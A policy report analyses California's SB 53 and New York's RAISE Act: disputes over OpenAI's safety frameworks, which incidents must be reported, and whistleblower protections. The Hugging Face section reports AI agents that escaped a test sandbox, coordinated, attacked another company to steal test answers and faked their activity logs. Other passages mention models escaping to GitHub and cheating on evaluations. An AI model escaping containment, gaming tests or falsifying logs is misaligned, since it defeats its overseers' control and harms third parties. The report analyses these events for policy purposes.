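OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that level for a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

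The High level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company wrote before SB 53 existed. A table in the framework lists the safeguards required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment", they include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, and the entry sets no other condition. The neighboring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

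The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that this broke the law because SB 53 had made the policy legally binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. According to the company, the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and the company's experts had confirmed this. In the system card, OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

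Two admissions in the system card weakened this defense. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment, so its case depended heavily on the safeguards not being required. It also admitted having no robust tests of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked this ability, especially since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

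OpenAI's reading has some support. The policy calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk in that row that misalignment safeguards most obviously address involves long-range autonomy. But a second table in the policy already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and reaches High in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

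Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, had read the wording much as the Midas Project later did, but qualified its reading with "probably". The text favors the Midas Project's reading, but the "probably" is some evidence that a careful reader could find the wording unclear before anyone had a reason to argue about it.

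SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework. It is less clear whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding in February. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose in May, but that document doesn't specify what served that purpose earlier. If the Preparedness Framework was binding in February, failing to follow it would violate the act. If another document was binding then, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the ban on misleading statements, which would be difficult because OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release.

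California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation, and there is no known ruling on the allegation.

The same safeguard came up again after the Hugging Face incident in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days, which seems to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

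Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the attack had shown that the models could do this. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached Critical, and promised a technical report after its review.

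### Binding documents and voluntary ones

By July, OpenAI had two policies with different legal standing. The top cybersecurity tier in its Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as "Critical" in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt development. Under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, deployment and continued development depend on whether OpenAI judges the risk acceptable. If the July models reached the top tier, the clearest promise to stop work on them was in the voluntary policy.

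OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The company's legally binding document overlaps with this voluntary one and refers readers to it for details of how the company governs deployment. The attorney general might therefore argue that some of the older, voluntary promises are also binding, but OpenAI could answer that it kept the documents separate to prevent this.

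Anthropic had earlier published a separate compliance plan for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the framework as the first such plan from a major AI company. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

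In February 2026 Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its frontier AI framework. That duty probably didn't apply here, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and not in the framework.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Admitting to them could force the company to slow down while competitors kept building. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. A legally enforceable promise to pause would add the threat of a fine to the commercial pressure, and a company can avoid both by promising less.

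An earlier case at xAI shows why precise promises are riskier for a company. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had already been in force, the attorney general could have compared the model's score with xAI's limit, which is much easier than deciding whether a safeguard was "appropriate".

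### How good the published frameworks are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list covers voluntary policies worldwide, so it doesn't show which companies have complied with SB 53.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

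European law requires similar documents, so California's law is not the only reason for the fuller frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the kinds of conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

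*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines one company's policy using affordance analysis, a method of working out what a text requires, encourages or merely allows people to do. The conclusion in the title is severe, but the policy does leave OpenAI a great deal of discretion. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Making such a policy legally binding would preserve that discretion, since a company that uses a power its framework gives it has not broken the framework.

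Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 itself with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data handling, and found only partial or vague alignment on a four-level scale. The principles come from a separate model of good AI governance, so a law limited to disclosure was unlikely to score well on all of them.

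These assessments are about the quality of a policy or of the law, not compliance. A framework could cover all ten of SB 53's subjects and still commit the company to very little.

### Whether the law only codifies existing practice

A common objection to SB 53 is that it requires companies to do what they were already doing. The legislature largely conceded this in the act's findings, which acknowledge that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) described much of the company's compliance document as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules through June 2026, attributed the overlap to politics, since the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored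 industry practice had become law.

The simplest reply is that not every company had followed the practice. According to METR, twenty companies had joined a pledge from a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, but it counted only twelve published policies in December 2025. Some of the other signatories may be too small for SB 53 to cover, but Gallagher reports that xAI published its full framework six months late. Tran (2025) writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that xAI had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing, and argues that the law compels disclosure from such laboratories.

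Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into duties with penalties. Before 2026, a company that ignored its published framework risked mainly criticism. It can now face a civil penalty for doing so or for falsely claiming compliance.

The law only partly limits how easily companies can withdraw their promises. A large frontier developer can no longer stop publishing a framework or let it lapse without breaking the law, but it can weaken the contents at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. It can also leave its strongest commitments out of the binding document from the start. Johnston, whose group brought the complaint against OpenAI, considers the law's demands very low, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

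Some of the law's defenders see this freedom as an advantage. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. The argument is strongest for details such as which test to use, since a test that is informative one year may be useless the next. It is weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the company making that decision also profits from releasing the model.

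Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but thinks companies shouldn't either. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for companies' accounts under the supervision of a federal regulator. A similar body for AI could set minimum safeguards and revise them as models changed, without a new statute each time. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they use national and international standards, so better standards would have a place in their frameworks, but it doesn't require companies to adopt any.

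## Which incidents must be reported

Besides publishing frameworks, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both laws use this term for certain serious events and define it in the same words. The definition is narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a California official concluded that the event fell below the reporting threshold.

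### The four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The act doesn't name them, so the names in the table are this report's own.

| Category | What must have happened | Is death or bodily injury necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone without authorization gets into a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result | Yes |
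| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No, if property damage exceeds $1 billion; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

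Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft until someone was hurt because of it, though a single minor injury would be enough.

The catastrophic-harm category has a much higher threshold. Property damage alone can meet it, although San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* counted it among three categories that require injury or death. Smaller disasters can fall outside the definition. Suppose a model gives expert help to a terrorist whose nerve agent kills 20 people. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, it has deceived no one, and it has done what its user asked, so the developer hasn't obviously lost control of it. On the most natural reading, the developer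 doesn't have to report the incident. The same is true of an autonomous cyberattack that does $900 million in damage and injures nobody, unless the model also deceived its developer.

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and an incident falls into that category only if it causes an injury. A model could therefore escape onto the internet and operate there for weeks without the developer having to report it as a loss of control.

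Only the deception category can apply before there has been any harm, but an event must meet several conditions to qualify. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, and must do so to get around controls or monitoring. Developers often run tests designed to get a model to disable its monitoring, and a model that does so in such a test has not caused a reportable incident. The same behavior during ordinary coding work could be reportable, but only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase.

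In the act's findings, the legislature called timely reports essential to informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The definition serves to report ongoing risks better than emerging ones, since three of its four categories apply only after the harm has happened.

### When the clock starts

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The act doesn't specify whether discovery means noticing the event or recognizing that it meets the definition. This matters most for deception, which may take weeks to establish. If engineers find falsified logs on 1 March and decide on 20 March that the model's behavior shows materially higher catastrophic risk, the report could be due on 16 March or 4 April.

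The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, sets a 72-hour deadline and removes much of this doubt. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. If the falsified logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report would be due on 4 March.

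Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a developer learns that an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. But this rule applies only to events that fit one of the four categories of incident. If a developer learns that its model has helped someone plan an attack for the next day, and the event fits none of these categories, neither law's 24-hour rule requires a warning.

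### What happens to a report

Cal OES receives reports through an online portal. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and invites both developers and members of the public to file confidentially. For example, an employee of a hacked company could use the portal. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public.

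The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, lists many questions that such a report could leave open. Officials would want to know how hard it was for a model to escape its test environment, what instructions and incentives it had, how long the company took to notice, and whether earlier incidents had given a warning. SB 53's incident reporting section, reproduced in full by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives Cal OES no power to demand the answers.

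California exempts the reports from its Public Records Act, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. Cal OES or the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section doesn't require the developer to tell the public or any victims about an incident.

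From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are few frontier developers. If Cal OES received only one report about a model deceiving its developer, even a short description might identify the company. Cal OES may have to keep the details very general.

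California's yearly report does not have to cover events that do not meet the definition. New York's report, due from 2028, can be broader because DIGIT must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the act it recommends.

Until the first California report appears, outsiders have little way of knowing how many incidents developers have reported. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents met the definition, that companies failed to notice them, or that companies didn't comply. In August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

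Incident reports may eventually go to the federal government instead of the states. Cal OES and DIGIT can each designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, which developers can then choose to follow. New York would still get a copy of each report, but SB 53 doesn't require one, so California might have to rely on federal officials to share the reports they receive.

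### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to the test.

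The evaluator METR later investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. No one has reported an injury.

Because no one was injured, the incident doesn't fit the compromised-weights or loss-of-control categories, even though the agents had escaped OpenAI's containment. It doesn't fit the catastrophic-harm category either. The definition of catastrophic risk covers hacking a company without human supervision, but the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category is deception, and Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions one by one in July.

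They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. At that time there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. False logs mislead the people who monitor a model, so this finding considerably strengthens the case for deception.

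Sources also disagree about whether the exception for evaluations applies. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled setting and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The statute's wording supports their reading. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and a test of hacking skill has a different purpose.

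Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and this incident fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. On the other hand, hundreds of agents had coordinated, escaped their developer's control and attacked a real company. Autonomous cyberattacks and evading control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. If a successful example of both doesn't show a material increase in risk, it is hard to see what short of a disaster would.

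Cal OES gave a firmer answer. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is correct, but in most such incidents people attack an AI company, and in this one an AI company's models attacked someone else.

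The incident may therefore have been reportable, if at least one of the models involved had passed the compute threshold. But a reporting duty that lawyers can still argue about months later is unlikely to give the state an early warning. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection to the definition. They argue that a company may need to investigate before it knows whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous, even though the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

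OpenAI disclosed the event anyway and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. California sued the company over the break-in in November 2026, so other state laws may apply to events outside the reporting duty.

If the event had qualified, whether OpenAI reported it on time would have depended on when the company discovered it. If OpenAI first recognized its own agents' role between 16 and 21 July, its report to Cal OES would have been due between 31 July and 5 August, after the public knew. Under New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force, the report would have been due between 19 and 24 July. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "an open question" what the company knew and when.

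Other incidents raised the same problem. OpenAI disclosed the day before its Hugging Face announcement that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either.

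The RAISE Act would probably not have changed the result. It was not yet in force, and the New York State Senate bill copies California's four categories word for word. Arnold and Llerena note that a law Illinois passed in 2026 does the same. New York's reasonable-belief standard affects when a developer must report, not which events count. The act covers only models with some connection to New York, so it could also miss an unreleased model that a company built and ran entirely in California.

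### Requests to widen the law

Soon after the attack, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong and had worked with Newsom to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign. By September he was more critical of the compromise. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it could have applied in several ways. Calvin was more cautious, saying that the earlier bill would have let the state start on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent a loss of control. Its safeguards might have made the escape less likely, though nobody can know whether they would have stopped it.

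Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it. It proposed that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and that the law require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

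OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the model that posted to GitHub, unless that model had also broken through a third party's security. It would not cover deception that stayed inside OpenAI's network, although the present law might.

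SB 53 already applies to models in internal use, so the request would change more for a model partway through training, which may not have passed the compute threshold yet. Calvin welcomed this part of the proposal. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so.

Others suspected that OpenAI was protecting its lead. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, a chief executive, worried that large companies could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors could. OpenAI said its own safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research. The Next Web quotes a Business Insider writer who thought OpenAI could also benefit by advertising how good its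 unreleased models were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down.

The concern about competitors is reasonable for monitoring and security, which are expensive. It is much weaker for incident reports, since writing a date and a short description takes little work. Lawmakers could require reports from every frontier developer and limit the expensive safeguards to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The change could be useful whatever OpenAI's motives are, and the company that its agents attacked asked for mandatory disclosure before OpenAI did.

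California's legislature did not amend the definition of a critical safety incident before its session ended on 31 August. It did pass two laws on outside verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes.

On 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including the recent ones (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). At a hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November included wider incident reporting.

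Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on those recommendations. Newsom planned an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for laws he expected to pass. The order can't change the definition, which is in the statute. Changing it will be up to the legislature that takes office on 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants to put "full incident reporting" into law.

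### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow definition, which the California Report recommended as a starting point, helps keep important reports from getting lost among trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena quote an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such attempt counted as an incident, Cal OES would have far more reports than it could study. According to Ziosi, how to sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

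An injury is also easier to identify than deception. A company needs to know which events it must report, because it can be penalized for failing to report one.

But reports of large disasters add little, because officials usually know about them already. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when no harm has followed. They would also cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. They argue that a wide range of events is reasonable as long as each report requires little.

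The table compares how the current definition and three proposals would probably treat the Hugging Face attack and two simpler events.

| Trigger | Hugging Face incident | Escape to the internet with no break-in elsewhere | Stolen weights, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act now | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception | Only if it meets every condition for deception | No |
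| OpenAI's request | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The loss-of-control incidents in Newsom's order | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas would also require companies to report a wider range of incidents than the state laws do. PYMNTS reports that companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. Including attempts would provide warnings that SB 53 misses, but if models make them as often as METR's tests suggest, the rule would need a threshold for how serious an attempt must be.

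The case for widening the state laws is strongest for stolen weights and for models that act outside their developer's systems without permission. These events are fairly easy to recognize and are serious even if nobody gets hurt. They should be much less common than models cheating on tests. Requiring companies to report, for example, any "unexpected" behavior would reveal more, but it would be hard to enforce because companies would disagree about what they had expected.

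Any reporting rule triggered by discovery of an incident can also reward a company for not looking. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more deception, and so have more to report, than one that hardly checks. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments, which a company can skip or do badly if the law sets no minimum standard. A company that voluntarily discloses an incident also attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

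To limit the burden of wider reporting, they suggest a developer could file a brief notice while it was still containing an incident and a full account afterward. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which officials could allow companies to anonymize and combine. They would also let an agency, by regulation, add new kinds of incident to the list of reportable events and drop those that had become well understood.

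## How whistleblowers, auditors and outside evaluators check the companies

Most of what a state learns under SB 53 or the RAISE Act comes from the developers. They write the frameworks, summarize their own risk assessments and decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. To learn what a company has left out, a state needs another source, such as an employee, an auditor or an outside group that has examined the company's models.

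SB 53 protects some employees who report to the authorities, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. Neither law requires an audit, but Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and California has created a voluntary system of outside verification. The most revealing outside reviews of 2026 were possible only because OpenAI and Anthropic gave the evaluator access.

### Whom SB 53 protects

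California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer has broken the law and tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. But an AI model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law, and the general law doesn't protect an employee who reports only a danger.

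As enacted, SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work poses a specific and serious danger to the public. The developer also can't use a contract or company policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. The same rules protect a covered employee who reports a violation of the act.

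The act protects these disclosures only if the employee makes them to

- the attorney general, including through an existing state hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee; or
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Under SB 53, a covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could cover a few members of a safety team or a large part of the staff. The text gives some support to the wider reading, though a court may have to decide. For the whistleblower rules only, the act counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, even if nobody is hurt, so an engineer who protects the company's data from theft might qualify.

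The table applies SB 53 and the general law to some invented cases at a large frontier developer.

| Disclosure | Protected? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could help terrorists make a nerve agent | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| A salesperson tells the attorney general about the same danger | Probably not, unless the disclosure also reveals a violation of law |
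| A salesperson tells the attorney general that the company ignored its own framework | Yes, under the general law |
| A contractor who tests models tells the attorney general about the danger or the violation | Probably not, though a court might treat a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee |
| A safety researcher tells a newspaper about the danger or the violation | No |

Even a protected warning may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has created a danger without breaking a law. The act also requires companies to send incident reports to Cal OES but doesn't list Cal OES among the recipients of an employee's warning about a danger. An employee can still report a violation there, because the general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency.

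SB 53 exempts individual whistleblower reports from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about them.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. It must update anyone who makes a report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

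Anonymity may be hard to keep. If only 20 people are allowed to use the channel and three of them worked on the model in question, the company can probably guess who wrote the report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded concern may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

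The rules for a lawsuit favor the employee. Suppose a safety researcher reports a danger to the attorney general in March, and the company fires her in April, citing poor work. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a court order while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

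For a company that violates the whistleblower rules, a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat than the state's penalty. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for such a violation, compared with up to $1 million for violating SB 53's publication and reporting duties. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

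Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that such suits will be long and expensive, partly because the act doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages. The act says its remedies add to those in other state laws, so an employee who reported a violation could also rely on the general whistleblower law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law is in a weaker position, because the general law doesn't cover that disclosure.

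### The late amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) confirm the change. An earlier version protected "an employee" who disclosed a catastrophic danger, while the final one protects only "a covered employee". Contractors also lost their protection.

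In partial reply, the Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee can still report a violation of SB 53 under general whistleblower law, a right the act expressly preserves. Because the act makes following safety frameworks a legal duty, an employee in any department can now tell the attorney general that a large developer broke its framework or misled the public about it. The amendments also extended the ban on retaliation from large developers to all frontier developers, and opened the internal reporting channel to reports of any violation of the act instead of only misleading statements.

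This reply works for reports of violations, but not for reports of dangers that break no rule. SB 53 requires so little of companies that a serious danger may involve no violation, particularly if the company's framework is vague. An engineer outside the safety team might be the first to notice that an unreleased model can design a pathogen. If the company has kept all its promises, that engineer has no clear protection for telling the state. The general law had failed to cover this situation, and the amendments removed SB 53's own protection for most staff.

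### Whether the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, although some secondary sources list such protection among its provisions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), for example, includes "employee protections for reporting safety concerns" in its summary. The rewritten article in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has ten sections, and none deals with employees or retaliation. The codified version published by the New York State Legislature lists the same ten sections. CSIS also names the act as one of the few frameworks in its comparison without whistleblower protection.

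The confusion probably comes from an early draft of the RAISE Act. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* correctly described anti-retaliation rules in the bill then before the legislature. According to MultiState, legislators later removed those rules.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but it preserves rights under other laws, so employees in New York still have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and dangers to public health or safety as well as legal violations, even when only one person is in danger. A contractor in New York could have better protection for reporting a dangerous model than one in California. But the law protects only people whose work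 falls under New York's employment law, and much of the frontier AI industry is in California.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

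The researchers published a letter a week later in which they denied wrongdoing and said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Each also gave an account of what had happened:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR and had given him no more details. Talking to METR, he said, was his job (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides).
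- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his superiors informed.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that she had told the executive "within minutes" of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

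OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." A spokesperson referred to a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch and CNBC reports. The company did not identify the policies or the information.

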